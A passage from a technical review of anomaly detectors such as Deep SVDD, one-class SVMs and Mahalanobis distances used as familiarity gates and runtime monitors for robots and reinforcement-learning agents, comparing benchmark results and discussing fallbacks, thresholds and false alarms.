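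A soft gate, which mixes the model's output with the fallback's, suits predicted values better than actions. A small change in the score produces only a small change in the output, which helps when another algorithm compares the outputs. But the average of two good actions can be a bad one. If the policy would swerve left around an obstacle and the fallback would swerve right, an equal mixture drives straight into it. Malaniya and colleagues' proof covers a system that picks one controller's action at each step, and a guarantee for the fallback does not extend to a blend.

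### Why the default matters

Whether a default value of 0 is cautious depends on the rewards. Suppose a robot receives −1 at every step until it reaches its goal. A familiar state 20 steps away has a value of −20, and one a single step away has a value of −1. Suppose the model also predicts −20 for an unfamiliar state with an anomaly score of 4. With a default of 0 and the settings above, the soft gate returns −0.36, which is higher than the value of being one step from the goal. A planner that maximizes value will therefore choose the unfamiliar state. If the robot instead received +1 for every step it stayed upright, 0 would be the value of falling immediately, and the planner would avoid the unfamiliar state.

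The obvious repair is to use the worst possible value. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99 (each later reward counts 1% less than the one before), that is −1/(1 − 0.99), or −100. The unfamiliar state now gets −98.6. But a soft gate lets some of the default leak into familiar states. At a score of 1, a true value of −20 becomes −29.5, so a harmless state looks half as bad again as it is. Reducing the softness to 0.1 brings the value back to −20.0. A more extreme default therefore needs a sharper gate, and in either case the robot will shun every unfamiliar state, including a useful short cut. (If the gate also operates during training, the default affects what the value function learns.)

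Defaults for other models need the same care. If a dynamics model defaults to predicting no change, it will predict that a car travelling at 30 metres per second gets no closer to the obstacle ahead, so this default is less cautious than it may seem.

### What a gate cannot repair

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late for the fallback to help. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) distinguishes three sets of states. In the *safe set*, nothing bad has happened yet. In the *recoverable set*, the fallback can still bring the system back without leaving the safe set. In the *trigger set*, the monitor raises no alarm. The trigger set must lie inside the recoverable set, because an alarm in a state that is safe but not recoverable comes too late.

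Suppose the fallback brakes at 6 metres per second squared. From 30 metres per second it needs 75 metres to stop, so if the car is 60 metres from an obstacle, the fallback can no longer prevent a collision. If the detector takes a second to raise the alarm, the car covers another 30 metres, so the obstacle has to be detectable from at least 105 metres away. If rain halves the braking force, that distance grows to 180 metres, so the same rain that makes the state unfamiliar also leaves the gate less time.

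An anomaly threshold also defines a trigger set, but nothing in Deep SVDD's training keeps that set inside the recoverable set. If the training data come from a skilled driver who often swerved around obstacles at the last moment, such close approaches are familiar and the detector does not trigger, even though a fallback that can only brake would crash. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) addresses this by training a monitor to predict whether a walking robot can still recover. The monitor hands control to a balancing policy when recovery looks doubtful or the prediction is too uncertain. Under the hardest pushes, it gave a confident warning of a fall an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. That may be enough time for an automatic controller to soften the fall, but it is hardly enough for a person to take over.

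The fallback can also be unsafe in the state that triggered it. If mud covers the camera, a detector may correctly flag the image but hand control to a backup that steers by the same camera. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that shared faults in sensing, models or timing can disable several safeguards at once, and recommends testing them together as well as separately. Stopping is the usual last resort, but it leaves the task unfinished and can be dangerous, for example when a vehicle is on a level crossing.

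False alarms can do harm when the response is drastic. In Han and colleagues' forecasting system, an alarm made the model discard its uncertainty estimate and learn faster for 50 steps. Some of these responses made the forecasts worse even though nothing had been wrong with the data.

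## How well the detectors detect when nothing acts on them

Researchers usually test a detector's scores alone before letting it control anything. They train it on familiar data, give it a mixture of familiar and anomalous inputs, and measure how well the scores separate the two. A wrong score does no damage in such a test, but no fallback makes up for it either.

### Digits, photographs and stop signs

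Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs. Each dataset has ten classes, and they ran one test per class, treating that class as normal. In each test, they trained the detector on about 5,000 to 6,000 images of only the normal class, then scored 10,000 images from all ten classes. They repeated every test with ten random seeds. The AUROC of the one-class version ranged from 88.5% to 99.7% on MNIST, and from 50.8% (birds) to 75.9% (ships) on CIFAR-10.

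Other methods took the same tests. An isolation forest splits the data at random values and gives high scores to points that a few splits are enough to separate from the rest. An autoencoder uses its reconstruction error as the score. AnoGAN searches a trained image generator for the closest match to the input. These are the AUROCs averaged over the ten classes, in per cent:

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
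|---|---|---|
| One-class Deep SVDD | 94.8 | 64.8 |
| Soft-boundary Deep SVDD | 93.5 | 63.3 |
| SVDD with a Gaussian kernel | 91.3 | 64.8 |
| Kernel density estimate | 86.9 | 64.9 |
| Isolation forest | 92.3 | 55.5 |
| Autoencoder | 89.7 | 59.4 |
| AnoGAN | 91.3 | 61.8 |

Deep SVDD clearly leads on the digits, but on the photographs a kernel density estimate (the Parzen method), which uses no neural network, does just as well. An AUROC of 65% means that an anomalous photograph scores lower than a normal one in about a third of pairs.

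Results differ widely between classes, which the averages do not show. One-class Deep SVDD was the best method for cars, cats, dogs and horses, but the kernel density estimate beat every deep method for deer, frogs and trucks, with 74.9% against 67.7% for frogs. Ruff and colleagues attribute this to the layout of the pictures. Most truck photographs divide into street below and sky above, and the deer and frog photographs tend to share their overall colours. Comparing whole images captures these similarities easily, whereas the convolutional layers in their network detect small local patterns. The choice of architecture therefore matters a good deal, and no setting of the loss makes up for a bad one. A camera bolted to a vehicle also produces pictures with a fixed layout, so an engineer would do well to try the kernel density estimate, which takes less computation, before a deep method.

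Deep SVDD's performance also depends on the random seed. Its AUROC for aeroplanes had a mean of 61.7% and a standard deviation of 4.1 points between seeds, whereas the kernel density estimate gives the same result every time. If the spread is roughly normal, about one training run in six scores below 57.6%, and an engineer with no anomalies to test on can't tell which runs those are.

These are results from 2018 with very small networks. The larger, pretrained network that Chong and colleagues used raised the CIFAR-10 average by only three or four points. (These are figures for Deep SVDD and shouldn't be taken as the limit of what any detector can do with such images.)

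In a smaller test, closer to driving, Ruff and colleagues trained detectors on 780 images of stop signs, then tested them on 270 ordinary stop signs and 20 that an algorithm had altered to fool a classifier. One-class Deep SVDD reached 80.3% and the autoencoder 79.1%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points for each, so neither is clearly better. Some of the highest anomaly scores went to ordinary signs that were badly cropped or photographed from an odd angle. The benchmark counts those as mistakes, though an engineer might want a gate to reject them.

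### Choosing settings without anomalies

Deep SVDD has many settings, such as the number of layers, the output size, the learning rate, the weight decay and when to stop training. For an ordinary classifier, an engineer tries several combinations and keeps the one that labels held-out examples best. With a one-class detector, there are no held-out anomalies to test on, so the engineer can only compare losses. But as Abu Zaid and colleagues' counterexample showed, a low loss is no evidence that the detector ranks inputs correctly, and a collapsed network has the lowest loss of all.

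A kernel density estimate doesn't have this difficulty, because a density must add up to 1 over the whole space. Held-out familiar states get a low density if the bumps are too narrow, because the states fall into the gaps, and also if the bumps are too wide, because probability is spread over empty regions. Ruff and colleagues could therefore use normal images alone to choose the width that gave the highest held-out density. Deep SVDD's loss contains no comparable penalty, so it can't serve the same purpose.

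Researchers running a benchmark can avoid the problem by using information that an engineer wouldn't have. For SVDD with a Gaussian kernel, Ruff and colleagues chose the kernel's width by its performance on a tenth of the test images, including anomalies, to give the older method a small advantage over their own. For both this method and soft-boundary Deep SVDD, they also tried two values of ν and reported the better result. If two settings give AUROCs of 60% and 66%, this procedure reports 66%, while an engineer who has to pick blindly gets 63% on average. The one-class version of Deep SVDD has no ν, so its figures aren't inflated in this way.

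An engineer can make artificial anomalies, for instance by blurring images or setting sensor readings to zero, and choose the detector settings that work best on them. This is probably better than using the loss to choose them, but it favours detectors that are good at detecting blur and dead sensors. Those detectors may be no better than others at detecting whatever actually goes wrong.

### One centre for many kinds of normal

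In all of these tests, the normal images showed a single kind of thing, which is rarely true of a robot's log. Suppose a robot arm works at two stations, with its base joint at −60 degrees for one and +60 degrees for the other, and a post stands between them. Deep SVDD's objective rewards the network for mapping both stations to the same centre. The easiest way to do that is to ignore the joint angle, but then 0 degrees, where the arm would hit the post, also maps to the centre. The network could instead use the absolute value of the angle, which would bring the stations together and keep the post apart from them, but the objective doesn't favour this over ignoring the angle. With a Gaussian kernel, the middle of the range does get a high score, as it did for the vehicle that was always either parked or on the motorway.

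The obvious remedy is to have several centres. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each of an agent's possible actions its own centre. They ran a trained policy, recorded the output of its next-to-last layer for each state, compressed that output to 50 numbers f(s), and sorted the results by the action that the policy chose. For each action a they computed the mean μ_a and the covariance matrix Σ_a, which holds the variance of each number and how the numbers vary together. The anomaly score of a new state is its distance from the nearest centre,

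M(s) = min over a: (f(s) − μ_a)ᵀ Σ_a⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_a).

This score is a squared *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between features. With a single feature of mean 10 and standard deviation 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations from the mean, so its score is 9.

The Mahalanobis distance is similar to Deep SVDD's score, but it takes the squared distance from a centre after a linear map instead of a trained network. The covariance of the data fixes this map, so gradient descent can't shrink it to zero. Sorting by action is only a rough way to separate kinds of normal state. A car steers straight ahead both in a tunnel and on a coast road, so these two kinds of state would still have to share a centre.

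### Faults hidden in the training data

Ruff and colleagues trained on perfectly clean classes, but real logs contain faults that nobody noticed. If a camera's lens was often smeared while the robot collected data, Deep SVDD pulls the smeared images toward the centre along with the others, so it scores the next smeared image as familiar.

One bad reading can make a simpler detector much worse at spotting others. The nine speed readings 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12 have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 1.2, so a faulty reading of 30 lies some 17 standard deviations from the mean. If the log also contains one faulty reading of 50, the mean rises to 14 and the standard deviation to about 12, and the reading of 30 is then only 1.3 standard deviations from the mean.

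Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried a robust version of their distance. It computes the mean and covariance from only the subset of a given size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which is roughly the most tightly packed subset. With a subset of nine speed readings, the method drops the 50 and recovers the original figures.

They tested both versions on agents that had learned six Atari video games. The anomalies were game screens with random noise, screens with small changes calculated to make the agent choose its worst action, and screens from a different game. Half of the test states were anomalous. Zhang and colleagues reported accuracy instead of AUROC, at a threshold that should give false alarms on 5% of familiar states if the features follow Gaussian distributions. These are some of their results, in per cent, for detectors estimated from clean data:

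| Game and anomaly | Ordinary distance | Robust distance |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, weak noise | 51.6 | 63.2 |
| Breakout, screens from Asterix | 50.4 | 90.6 |
| Asterix, screens from Space Invaders | 49.4 | 46.4 |
| Enduro, weak noise | 50.5 | 86.7 |
| Enduro, calculated changes | 99.4 | 95.9 |
| Fishing Derby, screens from Tutankham | 50.4 | 62.0 |

The robust distance looks far better in most rows, and it also mostly did better when the training data contained anomalies. But these accuracies depend on both how well the scores rank the states and where the threshold lies. A detector that accepts every state is right half the time, so an accuracy near 50% may mean only that the threshold was too high. The Enduro results suggest that this happened. With the ordinary distance, an accuracy of 99.4% on a balanced test means that at most 1.2% of familiar states were flagged, well below the intended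 5%. The robust distance scored exactly 95.9% on five of the six Enduro anomalies, which is what a detector gets if it catches every anomaly and flags 8.2% of familiar states. Part of the robust distance's lead may therefore come from a stricter threshold, and reporting AUROC would have shown how much.

A formula that assumes Gaussian features is an unreliable basis for a threshold. *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, calls the method MDX. It adds a variant that uses conformal inference and so needs no Gaussian assumption, and it extends the tests to classical control problems and driving. The 2021 experiments compared the method with simpler distances, such as one that ignores correlations and another that shares one covariance matrix among all actions, but not with the one-class SVM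 or Deep SVDD.

### Anomalies that no single state reveals

All the detectors so far score one state at a time, so no amount of training will let them detect certain faults. Suppose a fault changes how states follow one another but leaves each state as common as before. Because the score depends only on the state, the scores have the same distribution before and after the fault, and the AUROC is 50% for every detector of this kind, even one that has the true density. One example is a sensor that starts to report its readings half a second late, since every late reading is a real state that the robot was in a moment ago.

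Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, built tests around faults that persist over time, such as dust on a lens, which distorts successive pictures in much the same way. Earlier benchmarks had mostly added fresh random noise at every step or changed a constant such as gravity. In the new tests, the agent learned its task with noise already present, independent from one step to the next. At a random moment, the noise became correlated over time but stayed equally strong.

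For *one-step correlation*, the noise Y follows the rule Y_t = 0.95 Y_(t−1) + ε_t, where ε_t is a fresh random shock. If the shocks have variance 0.0975, Y has variance 1 at every step, the same as independent noise of variance 1, so a single reading isn't enough to detect the change. A pair of successive readings can reveal it, because the difference between them typically has a size of about 1.4 for independent noise and 0.3 for correlated noise.

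For *two-step correlation*, the rule is Y_t = 0.95 Y_(t−2) + ε_t. Each value depends only on the one two steps back, so even pairs of successive readings look the same as before. A detector needs at least three successive readings to detect the change.

The results follow this logic rather neatly in one case. PEDM, which Nasvytis and colleagues treat as the best earlier detector, trains several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and uses the prediction error as its score. On Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target, noise on the observations gave PEDM an AUROC of 81 to 87% when the correlation was one-step and 50 to 51% when it was two-step. (On two other tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-part pendulum, it stayed between 50 and 62% for both kinds. A detector that could notice a change in principle may still miss it.)

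Their own detector, DEXTER, computes a large set of statistics for each feature of the state over the last ten states, such as the number of peaks, the median and the correlation between successive values. A separate isolation forest scores each feature's statistics, and DEXTER averages the scores. When the noise affected the agent's observations, DEXTER beat PEDM and two detectors from statistics in 17 of 18 settings. Its AUROCs were mostly above 80%, except on Reacher, where they were between 60 and 63% for noise with two-step correlation. When the noise disturbed the actual state of the simulation, DEXTER came first in 11 of 12 settings, though its AUROCs on Reacher were only 51 to 70%.

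DEXTER did less well on older kinds of fault, such as a constant error in every action or a heavier body. For mild versions, its AUROC was between 71 and 76%, against 59 to 82% for PEDM. For severe versions, PEDM reached at least 90% in nine of ten cases, while DEXTER never got above 73%. DEXTER did worse on the severe version than on the mild one in nine of the ten comparisons, which is odd for a detector. Nasvytis and colleagues point to the window DEXTER needs for its statistics, and suggest combining the two methods. They didn't test a one-class SVM or Deep SVDD, although an isolation forest also learns from familiar data alone.

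### Scoring transitions

A one-class detector can be trained on transitions instead of single states. An engineer could train Deep SVDD on triples of state, action and next state, and a worn-out motor would then appear as an unfamiliar combination of a command and its effect, even if each was ordinary on its own. None of the studies here tried this, but several tested other detectors that use transitions.

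Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, trained five autoencoders to compress and reconstruct the next state, each with the current state as extra input. A transition that was rare in training should come out badly reconstructed, and the detector raises an alarm only if all five errors are above a threshold. The tests covered four simulated tasks, with 2,000 episodes each. In half of the episodes nothing had changed. In a quarter, the researchers changed the physics, for example by setting the pendulum's gravity anywhere from 0.1 to 50 when the agent had trained at 10. In the remaining quarter they disturbed the agent's actions at random. The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

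| Task and change | Five autoencoders | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, physics | 71.4 | 63.2 | 58.1 |
| Lunar lander, actions | 80.9 | 66.3 | 73.3 |
| Four-legged walker, physics | 86.0 | 85.3 | 51.2 |
| Four-legged walker, actions | 76.8 | 74.4 | 82.9 |
| Pendulum, physics | 69.6 | 70.0 | 57.9 |
| Pendulum, actions | 77.0 | 71.2 | 81.4 |
| Pole on a cart, physics | 73.7 | 64.7 | 63.3 |
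| Pole on a cart, actions | 75.7 | 73.3 | 77.9 |

The autoencoders ranked first on all four tasks when results were averaged over both kinds of change. DEXTER detected disturbed actions better than they did on three of the tasks, but it was much worse at detecting changed physics on all four. On the walker, it barely distinguished changed physics from normal operation.

The researchers also tested whether the autoencoders could pick out states that the agent had rarely visited in training, in an unchanged environment. Of these tests, this one is the closest to what a familiarity gate needs. The autoencoders' AUROCs ranged from 77.1% to 93.6%. A method that measures the agent's own uncertainty was about as good on the lander and better on the pendulum. The researchers again did not include a one-class SVM or Deep SVDD in the comparison.

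Prashant and colleagues promise guaranteed detection in their paper's title. They set the threshold so that a fraction δ of the errors on familiar transitions falls below it, and state that the detector then catches a share 1 − δ of anomalies. With a single autoencoder, this is true if unfamiliar transitions have errors at least as large as familiar ones. But guaranteeing 90% detection requires a δ of 0.1, so the detector also flags 90% of familiar transitions. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms, and they use five autoencoders to reduce them. However, requiring all five to agree also makes correct alarms rarer, so the original guarantee no longer applies.

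### Nine faults in a lunar lander

The studies above used different faults and different agents, so their figures are hard to compare. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine faults in one setting, a simulated lunar lander with eight numbers in its state and four possible engine commands. Every detector was fitted to 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps and tested on 20 flights per fault, with each fault starting at step 166. Five of the faults corrupted the recorded readings after the flight. The other four acted during the flight, because a broken engine changes where the lander goes and altering the recording afterwards wouldn't reflect that.

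Mittag and colleagues found that the usual way of computing an AUROC within a flight can be badly misleading. It compares scores after the fault with scores before it, but the later part of a flight differs from the earlier part even when there is no fault. When they pretended that a fault had begun at step 166 of normal flights, a detector that measures how fast nearby trajectories drift apart had an AUROC of 81%, and five others scored between 64 and 68%. So for the main results they compared each score with the score at the same step of a matching normal flight. This lowered the trajectory detector's AUROC from 90% to 54% and PEDM's from 94% to 87%. Nasvytis and colleagues compared steps before and after the change within an episode, so similar differences between early and late steps could have affected their figures.

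The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. "Window statistics" is a detector that, like DEXTER, summarises the last several steps. The last column gives the share of normal scores that would raise an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of anomalous scores.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Average steps until alarm | Normal scores flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
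| Noise on every reading | Window statistics | 99.9% | 0.1 | 0% |
| Readings drop to zero at random | Window statistics | 99.8% | 0.9 | 0% |
| Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 99.9% | 0 | 0% |
| All readings shift suddenly | Kernel density | 99.7% | 0 | 0.6% |
| Engine repeats an old command | Kernel density | 91.9% | 45 | 51% |
| Every movement is larger | PEDM | 92.7% | 297 | 17% |
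| Movements grow larger gradually | PEDM | 86.9% | 326 | 49% |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 69.7% | 323 | 85% |
| Movements are larger only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 63.6% | 334 | 88% |

Corrupted readings are easy to detect, but faults that leave each state looking normal are hard. Larger faults are also easier to detect than small ones. PEDM's AUROC rose from 61% when every movement was 15% larger than it should have been to 93% when movements were 120% larger.

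The density of states was the best signal for the stuck engine, which is a fault in the dynamics. This is compatible with the argument about single states, because repeating one command soon takes the lander to unfamiliar states where it never normally goes. The detector picks up this consequence of the fault, on average 45 steps after the fault begins. Whether that is soon enough depends on how long the lander can survive with a stuck engine.

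Mittag and colleagues didn't test a one-class SVM or Deep SVDD either. The most similar methods they tested were the kernel density estimate, which averaged 73.0% over the nine faults, and the Mahalanobis distance, which averaged 64.9%. PEDM averaged 87.4% and the window statistics 83.9%. A well-trained Deep SVDD network might score higher than the two similar methods, but if applied to single states it would still be subject to the limit that applies to all such detectors. These results come from one simulated task with one trained agent, and Mittag and colleagues present them mainly to demonstrate the benchmark.

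### What AUROC leaves out

PEDM had the best average AUROC in that benchmark but was the slowest to raise an alarm. It took 272 steps on average, out of the 334 that remained after the fault began, with a flight that ended without an alarm counted as 334. When movements were larger only while the main engine fired, PEDM never raised an alarm. The cause was its threshold, which Mittag and colleagues set at the highest score on held-out normal data. Most scores after a fault were higher than normal for that moment in the flight, which is enough for a high AUROC, but they didn't exceed the threshold. The window statistics took 49 steps on average to raise an alarm. For the fault that made every movement larger, their AUROC was 89.9%, against 92.7% for PEDM, but they raised the alarm after 27 steps instead of 297.

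A lower threshold would make PEDM faster but cause more false alarms, and AUROC doesn't show how many more either. It averages over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Suppose detector A gives 60% of anomalies a higher score than any familiar state and scores the other 40% just like familiar states. Its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. Detector B gives 60% of familiar states a lower score than any anomaly and can't distinguish the other 40% from anomalies, so its AUROC is also 80%. If the engineer allows false alarms on 1% of familiar states, A catches about 60% of anomalies and B catches 2.5%. If the engineer insists on catching every anomaly, B has to flag 40% of familiar states and A has to flag all of them.

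Whether A or B is better depends on how much harm a missed anomaly does compared with an unnecessary stop. Suppose one state in a thousand is unfamiliar. Per thousand states, A misses 0.4 anomalies when set to give no false alarms, and B gives about 400 false alarms when set to miss nothing. If a missed anomaly does as much harm as 100 unnecessary stops, A's errors are equivalent to 40 stops and B's to 400. If a missed anomaly does as much harm as 10,000 stops, A's errors are equivalent to 4,000 stops and B's are still equivalent to 400.

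## Trials on robots and simulated vehicles

The mildest response to an anomaly score is to let the robot continue and ask a person about the unfamiliar states afterwards. *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics* (Laskey, 2018) describes one such method, SHIV (Svm-based reduction in Human InterVention), which uses a one-class SVM. Other researchers have used a detector to steer a robot, slow it down or hand control to a person.

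### Choosing which states to ask about

SHIV is a variant of DAgger in which the expert labels only risky states, rather than giving the right action for every state the learner reaches, which can take thousands of labels. A state counts as risky if it is far from the training data or close to training states where the policy's action still differs from the expert's.

After each round, SHIV splits the training states into those where the policy's action matches the expert's and those where it doesn't, and fits a one-class SVM to each group. It treats a new state as safe only if the state lies inside the region around the matches and outside the region around the mismatches. A single SVM would classify a bend as familiar once the expert had labelled it, even if the policy always got it wrong, and the robot would stop querying the expert there.

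When actions are continuous, the policy's action rarely matches the supervisor's exactly, so an engineer has to choose how large an error still counts as a match. Laskey used the median error in one task, which means half of the training states count as mismatches however good the policy becomes.

The main test was a simulated car on a polygonal track. The policy received an overhead image, converted to 27,926 numbers that describe the edges in it, and steered left, right or straight ahead. The expert was a search algorithm that itself left the track 5.4 times per lap on average. Over 40 tracks, SHIV roughly matched the expert with 71% fewer labels than DAgger. In another simulation, a person with a game controller taught a robot arm to grasp an object without knocking others off a table, and SHIV needed 64% fewer labels over eight trials.

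The savings depend on the kernel width, as these averages for the driving task show:

| Kernel width | Labels requested | Times the car left the track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,122 | 5.8 |
| 50 | 3,864 | 5.7 |
| 150 | 1,859 | 5.9 |
| 200 | 1,524 | 6.1 |
| 250 | 1,536 | 6.3 |
| 350 | 521 | 13.2 |

With a width of 1, almost every new state is outside the familiar region, so SHIV queries the supervisor about nearly all of them. With a width of 350, it queries too rarely to correct the policy. Any width from 150 to 250 works well, but Laskey found that range by trying different widths on the task itself.

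These comparisons don't show how much of the saving in labels comes from the detector, because Laskey compared SHIV only with DAgger using labels for every state. Successive states on a track are very similar, so DAgger might also do well with labels for a random third of them.

In a separate test on 50 tracks, Laskey compared rules for choosing states by measuring what share of the truly risky states each rule classed as safe. SHIV missed the smallest share, followed by a plain one-class SVM. Rules based on the policy's confidence, disagreement among three policies or a kernel density estimate all missed more. But a rule can miss fewer risky states simply by flagging more states, and the test didn't count unnecessary questions.

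Another of Laskey's experiments suggests that people may give poor labels even when a detector picks the right moments to request them. Ten students taught a real robot arm to push an object away from its neighbours. When they steered the arm themselves throughout, the trained policy succeeded about 60% of the time. When they did part of the teaching by watching a video of the robot and marking what it should have done, as DAgger and SHIV require, the policy succeeded about 40% of the time. Five of the students then tried to reproduce their own steering by marking the video. The correlation between their marks and their steering was 0.60 for the arm's rotation and only 0.22 for its extension. Laskey's explanation is that people normally adjust their commands as they see the effects, which they can't do with a recording.

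### Steering back toward the demonstrations

*Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) uses a one-class SVM to correct the robot's movements during a run, which SHIV's alarms don't do. The method, Derivative-Free Recovery, is for tasks with hazards that nobody has programmed into the robot, such as pulling too hard on tissue during surgery. It assumes that the demonstrator never enters a dangerous state, so the robot can avoid the hazards by staying in states that the demonstrator might visit.

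Lee and colleagues fit a separate SVM for each time step of the task because a single SVM could easily exclude the starting position. In a 100-step task, starting positions make up 1% of the data, and an SVM with ν at 0.05 may leave out up to 5%. However, each separate SVM is trained on only one state from each demonstration. If the demonstrations run at different speeds, the method may need up to 100 times as much data.

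Each SVM gives a state x a value g(x), which is positive inside the familiar region, zero at its edge and negative outside. (This is the reverse of an anomaly score, so higher is better.) If the learned policy proposes an action u, the robot carries it out only when

g(x) > λ‖u‖,

where ‖u‖ is the size of the action and λ is a caution setting. With λ = 2 and g(x) = 0.5, the robot may make a movement of size 0.2, because 2 × 0.2 is 0.4. A movement of size 0.3 might take it over the edge, so recovery starts instead:

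1. Make a tiny movement in a random direction and compute g again.
2. If g has fallen, reverse the direction.
3. Make another limited movement in the chosen direction.
4. Ask the policy for a new action. If the action now passes the test, return control to the policy. Otherwise, start again from step 1.

The robot has to work by trial and error because it has no model of how its movements affect the state. With a model, it could compute the best direction before moving. In the example above, the two recovery movements must together be smaller than g(x)/λ, or 0.25. This limit approaches zero as g(x) does, so a robot that can't find its way back slows to a halt.

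The safety proof assumes that an action of size ‖u‖ changes the state by at most K‖u‖, and that g changes by at most L per unit of distance. An action can then lower g by at most LK‖u‖. If λ = LK, any action that passes the test leaves g above zero. The recovery movements can't take g below zero either, so a robot that starts inside the familiar region stays there. If that region contains no dangerous states, the robot never reaches one.

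These conditions are hard to meet. The limit on how far the state can change rules out outside disturbances and momentum, since a sliding object keeps moving when the action is zero. The familiar region must exclude every hazard, but an SVM with a wide kernel will include the gap between two demonstrated paths on either side of an obstacle. If each step has its own SVM, the proof also requires the next step's SVM to score the state at least as highly as the current one when the robot moves on, and nothing in the fitting ensures this. The proof does work with a single SVM for the whole task.

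Lee and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation without momentum, where a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a goal past two forbidden areas. They left the joint angles out of the detector's input because irrelevant features made the SVM need much more data. Averaged over different numbers of demonstrations, recovery led to 83% fewer collisions than the learned policy alone. The robot also finished the task 65% as often as with the policy alone, although the difference shrank with more demonstrations.

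A simpler gate, which stopped the robot near the edge of the familiar region, also had a consistently low collision rate, so most of the safety came from detecting the edge and stopping. Once the robot had enough demonstrations, the recovery movements let it complete more runs than stopping did. They also lengthened the average run from 0.13 seconds to 1.5 seconds.

The physical test used a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to follow a red line on a piece of gauze. The gauze lay on a platform that moved at random during the test but had stayed still during the demonstrations. A run counted as a collision if the tool strayed more than 4 millimetres from the line.

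| Outcome | Learned policy alone | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 24% | 52% |
| Halted | 0% | 36% |
| Collided | 76% | 12% |

Collisions fell by 84% and completed runs more than doubled. This is strong evidence that a familiarity score can guide a real robot, but the task suited the method unusually well. The demonstrations never left the line, so the policy had no examples of how to return to it. Being unfamiliar and being off the line were almost the same thing, so raising g meant moving back toward the line. The proof doesn't apply to this test, because its main condition fails when a moving platform can change the state while the robot stands still. The remaining collisions therefore don't contradict it.

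Replacing the SVM with Deep SVDD would be riskier than it looks, because the robot follows the score's slope to recover. A score that rises somewhere near the edge of the data is enough for stopping, but if the network has a density inversion, following the slope will take the robot away from the demonstrations.

### Deep SVDD in a braking simulation

Cai and Koutsoukos tested their Deep SVDD monitor on a simulated emergency braking system. The monitor combines conformal p-values from the last few images into a martingale. In the braking system, one network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a learned controller uses that distance and the vehicle's speed to brake. The vehicle starts about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour and should stop 1 to 3 metres short of the car. In familiar conditions, the distance estimate is off by about half a metre on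 average.

The disturbance was rain, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and training covered levels up to 20. In some test runs the rain gradually rose above 20. It affected the camera's view but not the tyres' grip. In one of these runs, the error in the distance estimate eventually grew to almost 11 metres and the vehicle hit the car in front.

For comparison, Cai and Koutsoukos built a second monitor around a *variational autoencoder*. Its encoder produces a range of possible codes for each image, so the decoder can generate several reconstructions. The monitor computes a p-value for each reconstruction and combines them. The table shows the results on 108 familiar runs and 92 runs with too much rain, with each monitor at the alarm setting that gave it the fewest false alarms. Both monitors detected all 92 rainy runs.

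| Monitor | Runs with a false alarm | Average delay | Typical computing time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD, last 5 images | 1 of 108 | 1.04 s | 2.2 ms |
| Deep SVDD, last 10 images | 0 | 0.89 s | 2.2 ms |
| Deep SVDD, last 20 images | 0 | 0.66 s | 2.2 ms |
| Autoencoder, 5 reconstructions | 0 | 0.99 s | 18.7 ms |
| Autoencoder, 10 reconstructions | 0 | 0.93 s | 37.4 ms |
| Autoencoder, 20 reconstructions | 0 | 0.92 s | 75.2 ms |

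The camera delivered an image every 50 milliseconds. Deep SVDD was fast enough to keep up at any of these settings, but the autoencoder with 20 reconstructions would fall behind. Deep SVDD with 20 images also raised the alarm soonest, though this may be partly because the two monitors accumulate evidence differently. The Deep SVDD monitor uses several images, while the autoencoder monitor uses several reconstructions of each image. On one familiar run, a speed limit sign raised the autoencoder monitor's output more than Deep SVDD's, which Cai and Koutsoukos attributed to the window of images.

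(The Deep SVDD network used ELU units, which level off at −1 for very negative inputs and can therefore act as biases. In principle this network could have collapsed, but it evidently didn't.)

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it appears. With none in 108 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 2.7% of runs, at 95% confidence. The run that Cai and Koutsoukos describe in detail lasted 7 seconds, and if that was typical, the 108 runs add up to about 13 minutes of driving. They also searched for alarm levels that gave short delays, and don't mention using separate runs for the search. The choice of level affected the number of false alarms, since Deep SVDD with 20 images gave one at a level of 16 and none at 17.

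Cai and Koutsoukos ended the simulation at the first alarm and recorded whether it was correct, so the alarm didn't brake the vehicle. At 25 metres per second, a vehicle covers about 17 metres in 0.66 seconds, and the trial doesn't show whether a fallback could have stopped it in the remaining distance. Because the rain increased gradually, the distance estimate may still have been fairly accurate when the alarm came.

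They also tested both monitors on a self-driving network that attackers had tried to mislead with black lines painted on the road. The monitors raised an alarm in all 105 runs with painted lines, but the vehicle crashed in only 69. In the other 36, the network drove well enough despite the unfamiliar images. A gate that stopped the vehicle at each alarm would have prevented every crash but also caused 36 unnecessary stops.

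### Deep SVDD on a walking robot's images

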